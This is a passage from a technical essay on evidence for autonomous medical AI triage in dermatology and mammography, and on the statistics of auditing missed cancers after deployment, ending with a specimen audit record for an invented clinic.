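Earnshaw and colleagues' study is one of these. Dermatologists remotely reviewed 519 of the 1,230 cases, including all proposed discharges. The software could not use the image in 208 of the 519. Of the other 311, the dermatologists discharged 231 and called 80 in. Four of those 80 had cancers that the software had labelled benign: one squamous cell carcinoma and three basal cell carcinomas.

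The reported sensitivity of 95.3% reflects seven missed cancers. Used alone, DERM would have cleared four of them. It labelled the other three actinic keratosis, a pre-cancer, and one of those was an invasive melanoma. These three patients did see a dermatologist, but Earnshaw and colleagues warn that another hospital might give that label a low priority. The rates in the paper imply about 149 cancers among the biopsied lesions, which gives the software alone a cleared-miss rate of 2.7% (4 of 149; 95% confidence interval 0.7% to 6.7%). This count excludes cancers that both the software and the remote dermatologist called benign.

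Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing the human review may be premature. Whether four cancers justify 311 reviews depends on how much weight a missed cancer gets relative to a review. In the invented clinic, missing a basal cell carcinoma counts as much as 10 reviews and missing a melanoma counts as much as 100. Even if the squamous cell carcinoma counted as a melanoma, the four cancers would justify only 130 reviews. But the result does not rule out a melanoma risk of just under 1% among these patients, which would be enough to justify the reviews.

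DERM's manufacturer, Skin Analytics, has much more data. In *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, all Skin Analytics employees, report on 116,419 lesions assessed between December 2023 and November 2025, including 1,889 melanomas. Sensitivity ranged from 94.6% to 98.1%, depending on lesion type. Of the lesions that the software classified as benign, 99.9% were not melanomas and 99.5% were not skin cancers. A dermatologist also read every lesion, which avoids the problem of checking only the suspicious ones. For benign lesions without a biopsy, however, the dermatologist's opinion was also the reference diagnosis, so a cancer that both the software and the dermatologist missed counts as a correct result. Nearly a quarter of the lesions had no confirmed outcome.

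In a study presented at the European Academy of Dermatology and Venereology's 2026 meeting, software could discharge patients. According to HealthDay (2026), Thomas and colleagues at Imperial College London followed 8,391 patients at two hospital sites, and 86% of them agreed to an autonomous decision. A dermatologist reviewed photographs of the high-risk cases.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
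| Software's benign classifications | 37% | 32% |
| Patients actually discharged by the software, after exclusions | 31% | 25% |
| Further patients discharged by a remote dermatologist | 24% | 25% |

The exclusions removed about a sixth of the planned discharges at the first site and a fifth at the second, so a hospital that plans its staffing around the software's raw clearance rate will have too few dermatologists. Thomas and colleagues estimate that the pathway saved 2,851 hours of clinicians' time compared with face-to-face appointments. The biopsy rate was also lower, at 26% to 29% rather than 43%. Fewer biopsies could mean fewer needless procedures or more missed cancers. The study also did not randomise patients, so the two groups may have differed.

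HealthDay reports that false negatives were "rare" and that no adverse outcomes occurred within the available follow-up, but it gives neither the number of false negatives nor the length of follow-up. "Rare" could describe very different levels of safety. The software discharged between 2,100 and 2,600 patients. If 6% of the 8,391 had cancer, the share NICE reports for urgent referrals in the UK, there would be about 500 cancers. Missing 2% of them would send ten patients with cancer home, and missing 10% would send 50 home. Even 50 would be only about 2% of the patients discharged.

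The NHS is expanding this kind of pathway. *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that DERM is going live from autumn 2026 in all 18 NHS trusts in a region of 9 million people. Skin Analytics expects the software to free 13,500 consultant hours a year there.

Saved hours do not necessarily shorten waiting times. *Real-world effectiveness of AI-assisted lesion triage on cancer waiting times* (Carson, Fleming and colleagues) compared waiting times before and after 24 NHS trusts introduced software of this kind. The share of patients waiting more than 28 days for a diagnosis fell at some trusts and rose at others. If delay in diagnosis makes a melanoma more harmful, a pathway that finds the same cancers later is worse, even though its system recall is unchanged.

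### Fewer mammogram readers, or none

Mammography has stronger evidence, from a randomised trial that tested the software and its readers together. The Swedish MASAI trial assigned about 106,000 women to either standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or screening with software that gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9 and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University.

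*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, including interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds. The figures below are from Sánchez's review.

| | With software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
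| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The ratio of interval cancers was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial shows that the new arrangement was not unacceptably worse, but does not prove that it prevented interval cancers. Because the trial measured the women's outcomes, its results include any effects of workload, prevalence and automation bias on the radiologists. However, it changed both the number of readers and what they saw on the screen, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from the marks.

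At least one radiologist read every scan in MASAI, so the trial is not evidence for clearing mammograms unread. In a separate set of archived mammograms, the software version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the screen-detected cancers and a score between 1 and 9 to the other 12.9%. A radiologist could still find such lower-scoring cancers in MASAI, but a programme that cleared every scan below 10 would miss them. A newer version of the software raised the 87.1% to 93.5%, so a software update can change how many cancers fall below a fixed threshold.

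ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish study, came closer to testing software alone. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's results. Scans with a high software score went to a consensus conference even if neither radiologist had selected them, so the researchers could compare different combinations of readers on the same women. One radiologist with the software found 1.04 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09), and the software alone found 0.98 times as many (0.93 to 1.04).

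Radiologists still read the mammograms in ScreenTrustCAD, so no woman was sent home on the software's decision alone. The study also compared the total number of cancers found, and software could match the radiologists' total while missing some cancers they found, if it found others they missed. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates an average across MASAI, ScreenTrustCAD and a Korean study but advises against using it because the three studies addressed different questions.

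Much of the evidence on designs that clear scans with no reader comes from archives, including Shafie and colleagues' tests of TRUST. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 examinations in which radiologists would read only the scans that software rated as high-risk. This could cut their reading by about 70% and would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. At MASAI's detection rate of 6.4 per 1,000, that would be about 17 missed cancers per 100,000 women.

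In a prospective trial, software screened 900 people with diabetes for diabetic retinopathy without a specialist. It had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which met the targets set for the FDA, according to Sánchez. It therefore missed about one in eight patients with the disease. Because no specialist read the images at that visit, system recall could be no higher than the software's 87.2%.

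## Auditing missed disease after deployment

When software clears patients by itself, the clinic doesn't find out which of them have melanoma. Dermatologists examine the referred and flagged lesions, and biopsies confirm the cancers, but cleared patients go home without a definite diagnosis. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.75, the invented clinic's software clears 14 of the 250 melanomas, and dermatologists see the other 236. If the clinic calculates recall only from the patients dermatologists examined, and the dermatologists miss nothing, it gets 236 out of 236, or 100%.

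### Correcting for unexamined patients

Statisticians call this error partial verification bias. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025) illustrates it with a heart scan for coronary artery disease. Of 2,688 patients who had the scan, only 471 also had angiography, the invasive test that settles the diagnosis.

| Scan result | Patients | Had angiography | Disease confirmed |
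|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1,423 | 427 | 195 |
| Negative | 1,265 | 44 | 5 |

Among the patients who had angiography, the scan found 195 of 200 cases, a sensitivity of 97.5%. But 30% of patients with a positive scan had angiography, compared with 3.5% of those with a negative one, so this figure excludes most of the missed cases.

Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It assumes that, among patients with the same scan result, the disease is as common in those who did not have angiography as in those who did. That gives 1,423 × 195/427, or about 650 cases among patients with positive scans, and 1,265 × 5/44, or about 144 among those with negative scans. The corrected sensitivity is 650/794, or 81.9%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 68% to 93%, because the estimate of 144 is based on five cases.

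The correction fails if doctors choose whom to test for reasons that the data do not record. Arifin and Yusof also tried a method that allows the choice to depend on the disease itself, and estimated the sensitivity at 71%. In the invented clinic, suppose 70 cleared patients return because a mole has grown, and biopsies find melanoma in seven of them. Applying that 10% to all 7,000 cleared lesions would give 700 missed melanomas instead of 14. The clinic therefore has to choose the lesions for checking at random, or at least with known probabilities.

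### What 350 re-readings can show

Suppose dermatologists re-read a random 5% of the cleared lesions, or 350 of the 7,000. The residual prevalence is 0.2%, so they should find 0.7 melanomas on average. The next table assumes they recognise every melanoma in the sample.

| True residual prevalence | Melanomas per 7,000 cleared lesions | Chance of finding none | Chance of finding three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
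| 0.2% | 14 | 50% | 3% |
| 0.4% | 28 | 25% | 17% |
| 1% | 70 | 3% | 68% |

An audit of this size can reveal a fivefold rise in missed melanomas, but usually not a doubling. To show with 95% confidence that residual prevalence is below 0.4%, the dermatologists would have to re-read 748 lesions without finding a melanoma. Software with a true prevalence of 0.2% would pass that test only 22% of the time. To give it an 80% chance of passing, the clinic would need about 4,900 re-readings and would have to allow up to 12 melanomas among them. If the software clears 7,000 lesions a year and the dermatologists re-read 350 of them, 4,900 re-readings would take 14 years.

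Estimates of recall from such small counts are also unstable. If the dermatologists find no melanomas among the 350, the estimated recall is 100%. Each melanoma they find represents 20 among all the cleared lesions, so one lowers the estimate to 236/256, or 92%, and a second lowers it to 86%. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, found the same problem in published research. A study of a test for human papillomavirus found no false negatives and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. Cronin and Vickers calculate that a single false negative would have reduced it to 70%.

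A clinic that finds no misses should therefore report an upper limit on how many there could be. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026) give an exact limit for a random sample without misses in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*. They developed it for software that searches health records for a diagnosis, where reviewers check every positive record and a sample of the negative ones. If a clinic re-reads 350 of 7,000 cases and finds no misses, the limit is 71 missed melanomas among the 7,000. The software's recall could then be anywhere from 77% to 100%.

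These calculations assume that the dermatologist's second look is always correct. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls it differential verification when a study checks positive and negative results by different methods, and warns that a weaker check on the negative results makes both sensitivity and specificity look too high. If dermatologists recognise only 78.6% of melanomas, the pooled figure from the meta-analysis described earlier, the chance that they find none among the 350 rises from 50% to 58%. The clinic can reduce one source of error by mixing the audit photographs with ordinary referrals, so the dermatologist does not know which lesions the software cleared.

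### Reading more lesions near the threshold

If most missed melanomas score just below the lower threshold, dermatologists will find more of them by concentrating on lesions with those scores. All cleared lesions in the invented clinic have the same score, so suppose a finer model divides them into two groups. The 1,000 lesions nearest the threshold include eight melanomas, and the other 6,000 include six.

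| Re-read near the threshold | Re-read from the rest | Melanomas found on average | Chance of finding none | Standard deviation of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 300 | 0.7 | 49% | 16 |
| 112 | 238 | 1.1 | 30% | 14 |
| 250 | 100 | 2.1 | 9% | 19 |

To estimate the total, the clinic has to weight each melanoma by the number of lesions it represents. In the last row, a melanoma near the threshold counts as 1,000/250 = 4, and one from the rest counts as 6,000/100 = 60. This plan finds the most melanomas but gives the least precise total, because each melanoma found among the low scores adds 60 to the estimate.

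The second row is the most precise. It uses Neyman allocation, which allocates re-readings to each group in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation. The clinic does not know those standard deviations in advance, so Tang and colleagues propose estimating them from a random pilot sample and switching to the unequal plan only if the expected gain is worthwhile. In their simulations, the unequal plan improved precision when misses were concentrated in some risk groups and helped little when the risk score was weakly predictive. The simulated diseases affected 5% to 20% of patients, so a pilot in a melanoma clinic would contain far fewer misses.

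Every cleared lesion needs some chance of being selected for audit. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests using scarce labels on the cases where the model is most uncertain, since models often do worst there. This is a reasonable way to look for deterioration, but an audit restricted to uncertain cases would never find a melanoma that the model confidently calls benign. Re-reading photographs would also miss any melanoma that dermatologists cannot recognise from a photograph.

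### Waiting for missed cancers to appear

Some missed melanomas are diagnosed later, when the patient returns or visits another hospital. The clinic can collect these cases from several sources.

| Source | Typical delay | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat visits | Weeks to months | Patients who do not return or who go elsewhere |
| Incident reports | Days to months after the diagnosis | Misses that no clinician notices or reports |
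| Cancer registry | The follow-up period plus months of processing | Melanomas not yet diagnosed, and often which mole was the cancer |
| Interval cancers | Up to the next screening round | Slow-growing cancers that cause no symptoms before that round |

A registry is the most complete of these sources because it covers other hospitals too. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* (2025), which covers DERM, lists England's national cancer registry as a possible data source. But a registry may record only "melanoma of the trunk" for a patient with several moles on the back, and someone then has to compare the pathology report with the photograph to identify the mole.

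Registry data also arrive too late to protect many patients. Suppose a fault doubles the clinic's missed melanomas from 14 to 28 a year. If the clinic follows patients for 12 months and the registry needs another six months, the software will have missed about 21 extra melanomas before the first complete results arrive.

Screening programmes can also find missed disease by tracking interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. The MASAI trial used them to compare its two groups. Some interval cancers grew after the mammogram, so a radiologist has to review the original image before calling one a miss. Skin clinics have no fixed screening round, so they need to set a follow-up period, such as the 12 months in the specimen target.

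Incident reports are useful for investigating single cases, but they cannot be used to estimate how often disease is missed, because nobody knows how many misses went unreported. For the same reason, a year without reports is weak evidence of safety.

### Cameras, patients and software updates

Recall can fall even if nobody changes a threshold. A new camera might make pigment look paler, so that some melanomas score below the lower threshold. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) notes that collections of chest X-rays differ markedly in scanner vendor, imaging protocol and disease prevalence. If a new camera is the problem, scores should change at one site from the day it was installed. Staff can test for this by photographing the same lesions with the old and new cameras.

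A change in prevalence can change the number of missed cases without changing recall. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2018) point out in *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift* that thresholds tuned on old data do not adapt when a disease becomes more or less common but looks the same as before. Suppose melanomas rise from 2.5% to 5% of the clinic's lesions. The software still clears 5.6% of them, but the number of missed melanomas per 10,000 lesions doubles to 28. The stated probabilities are now too low, and a lesion scored at 0.005 has an actual risk of about 1%. To keep following its cost rule, the clinic would have to halve the lower threshold or correct the probabilities.

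The share of lesions cleared would fall only from 70% to 68%. In a month with 830 lesions, chance can move this share by three percentage points in either direction, so staff would probably not notice the drop. The share flagged would rise from 1.0% to 1.8%, or from about eight lesions a month to 15. That many flags would occur by chance in one month in 40. The clinic should therefore monitor the three actions separately.

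A change in the patients can be harder to detect. If people start coming in with earlier, fainter melanomas, the software may clear more of them while the overall distribution of scores stays almost the same. Changes in patients' ages or skin types, or in the thickness of the melanomas surgeons remove, can give some warning, but only reference diagnoses can show that recall has fallen.

Software updates are easier to check because the clinic can run archived melanoma images through both versions. It should look for melanomas that the old version referred and the new one clears, which can occur even if the new version is more accurate on average. NICE expects DERM's manufacturer to report which version it tested and how it will monitor the effect of later updates.

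US federal regulations for medical laboratories (eCFR) offer a model for what to do when a check fails. They require a laboratory that runs the same test on different instruments to compare the results twice a year. If control samples fail, the laboratory must re-examine every patient result since the last acceptable run. Under the re-examination rule, the invented clinic would have to re-read about 580 cleared lesions after a failed monthly check, or 7,000 after a failed yearly one.

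The clinic should agree on its responses before it sees any results. A workable set might be as follows.

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| New camera or software version | Dermatologists read every lesion it clears until it passes a comparison with the old one |
| Unusual share of lesions cleared or flagged | Compare sites and cameras, and re-read an extra random sample |
| Missed melanomas score just below the lower threshold | Reduce the lower threshold |
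| Three or more melanomas among 350 random re-readings, or archived melanomas newly cleared | Suspend clearing and re-read lesions cleared since the last successful check |

A stricter threshold helps only if the missed cases have scores close to it. If an audit finds melanomas with very low scores more often than expected, the clinic has to suspend clearing.

### Results for each group of patients

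A low overall miss rate can hide a high one for a particular group. Suppose 25 of the clinic's 250 melanomas are on the palms, soles or nails, and the software clears seven of these and seven of the other 225. The overall cleared-miss rate is 5.6%, but the rate is 28% for melanomas on the palms, soles or nails and 3% for the rest.

Abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested uniform confidence thresholds on five image and text datasets. Average accuracy rose on all five as the models abstained more. On one text dataset, halving coverage raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, widening the gap from 12 to 20 percentage points. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

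One of the five collections contained 156,848 chest X-rays, which the model checked for fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube and fail on patients who have fluid but no tube, who may still need a diagnosis. On these X-rays, more abstention sometimes raised accuracy slightly in the worst group and sometimes lowered it. Jones and colleagues explain that the model makes many confident errors in the worst groups, and a confidence threshold does not refer those cases.

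Abstention worked better with models trained to perform equally well in every group before any abstention, improving accuracy in all groups. But this training requires developers to know each patient's group, and a later medical study found less consistent results.

*Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis* (Mehta, Shui and Arbel, 2023) used 24,947 skin images to compare patients under 60 with older ones. With an ordinary model, removing the most uncertain predictions narrowed the accuracy gap between the age groups. A model trained on equal numbers from both groups had a smaller gap at first, but removing uncertain predictions widened it. The training method that had worked for Jones and colleagues narrowed the gap for some diagnoses and slightly widened it for others. So a developer cannot assume that abstention helps or harms a group, or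 that balanced training is enough to make it fair. Both studies measured accuracy rather than missed disease, so a clinic still has to count the dangerous cases cleared in each group.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) adds that uncertainty is often concentrated in groups with little training data. A system may then refer patients in these groups more often, which makes their care depend more on the quality and speed of human review. An audit should report referral rates and waiting times by group, as well as missed disease.

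For some groups, a single clinic will never have enough cases to check recall. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* states that Black and Asian patients account for 0.5% of UK skin cancers. If the same share applied to melanoma, the invented clinic would see about one such case among its 250 melanomas. Collecting the 59 cases needed to show 95% recall would take 11,800 melanomas, or about 47 clinics of this size. Skin Analytics also says there is no evidence that DERM performs worse on black or brown skin, but with so few cases, a large difference could go unnoticed. NICE's requirement for a second reading in these patients protects them while hospitals pool data.

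### Rules for audits

Device law requires manufacturers to monitor their products but leaves much of the audit design to them. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires a plan for collecting data on a device in use, and manufacturers must report most serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. In the United States, manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that a device may have contributed to, and the FDA can order further surveillance of certain devices. Neither system requires anyone to re-read a set percentage of cleared cases, and incident reporting starts only after someone notices the harm.

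In its plan for DERM, NICE is more specific about the data it wants: diagnostic accuracy, the number of lesions discharged as benign, disagreements between DERM and current practice, and patients' skin types. Since March 2026, it has also asked for separate data on services where the software works alone and services where a clinician reviews its decisions. Without this separation, a pooled figure could consist mostly of reviewed cases. In the same update, NICE moved the comparison of DERM's accuracy with that of remote dermatologists from "essential" evidence to evidence that "further supports" its decision.

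The manufacturer is responsible for collecting this evidence over three years, and NICE checks progress every year. Under the 2025 version of the plan, NICE "will withdraw" its guidance if the company does not meet the monitoring conditions, but under the current version it "may" do so. Skin Analytics says hospitals do not have to take part in extra evidence collection unless they agree to it. A hospital could therefore use DERM to clear patients without running its own audit for NICE, although NICE advises regular monitoring of the software's performance.

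US cervical screening has a much stricter rule. Federal regulations require laboratories to re-screen at least 10% of the Pap smears that their screening staff call negative, including randomly selected cases and cases from patients with a higher than average risk of cervical cancer. A qualified colleague must finish the second reading before the laboratory reports the result, so patients benefit immediately if the audit finds an abnormality.

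A 10% rule would mean 700 re-readings in the invented clinic. There would still be a one-in-four chance that dermatologists found no melanoma in any of them, so the rule would be more useful for helping individual patients than for measuring recall.

When a patient has a high-grade abnormality or cancer, the regulations also require the laboratory to review all her available negative smears from the previous five years. If it finds an error that affects her current care, it must tell her doctor. The laboratory also has to compile and evaluate its statistics every year, including how many negative smears a second reading reclassified as abnormal.

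A skin clinic could do the same look-back for every new melanoma, wherever it was diagnosed, by checking whether the software had cleared an earlier photograph of the lesion. This has an advantage over re-reading cleared lesions, almost all of which are harmless, because each search starts with a known melanoma. It still misses patients whose melanoma nobody has diagnosed.

### A specimen audit record

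The record below covers an invented year in which the clinic re-reads 10% of cleared lesions. Its recall estimate assumes that dermatologists recognise every melanoma they see.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Period and software | January to December, version 4.2, thresholds 0.01 and 0.75 |
| Actions | 7,000 cleared, 2,900 referred, 100 flagged |
| Melanomas confirmed after referral or flagging | 236 |
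| Audit sample | 700 cleared lesions, chosen at random and re-read before patients received their results |
| Melanomas in the sample | 1, with a model probability of 0.002 |
| Estimated melanomas among all cleared lesions | 10 (95% confidence interval 1 to 53) |
| Estimated recall of the software | 96% (82% to 99.6%) |
| Look-back from later diagnoses | 3 further cleared melanomas, so at least 4 in total; 12-month follow-up complete only for January to March |
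| Skin types 5 and 6 | 1 melanoma, referred; too few cases for an estimate, so second reading continues |
| Changes during the year | New camera at one site in September; 4 flags in 1,000 lesions there, against about 10 expected |
| Recall target | Neither confirmed nor contradicted by this sample |
| Decision | Suspend clearing at the site with the new camera and re-read all lesions cleared there since September; continue elsewhere with 10% re-reading |
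| Responsibility | Named consultant dermatologist; next review in three months |
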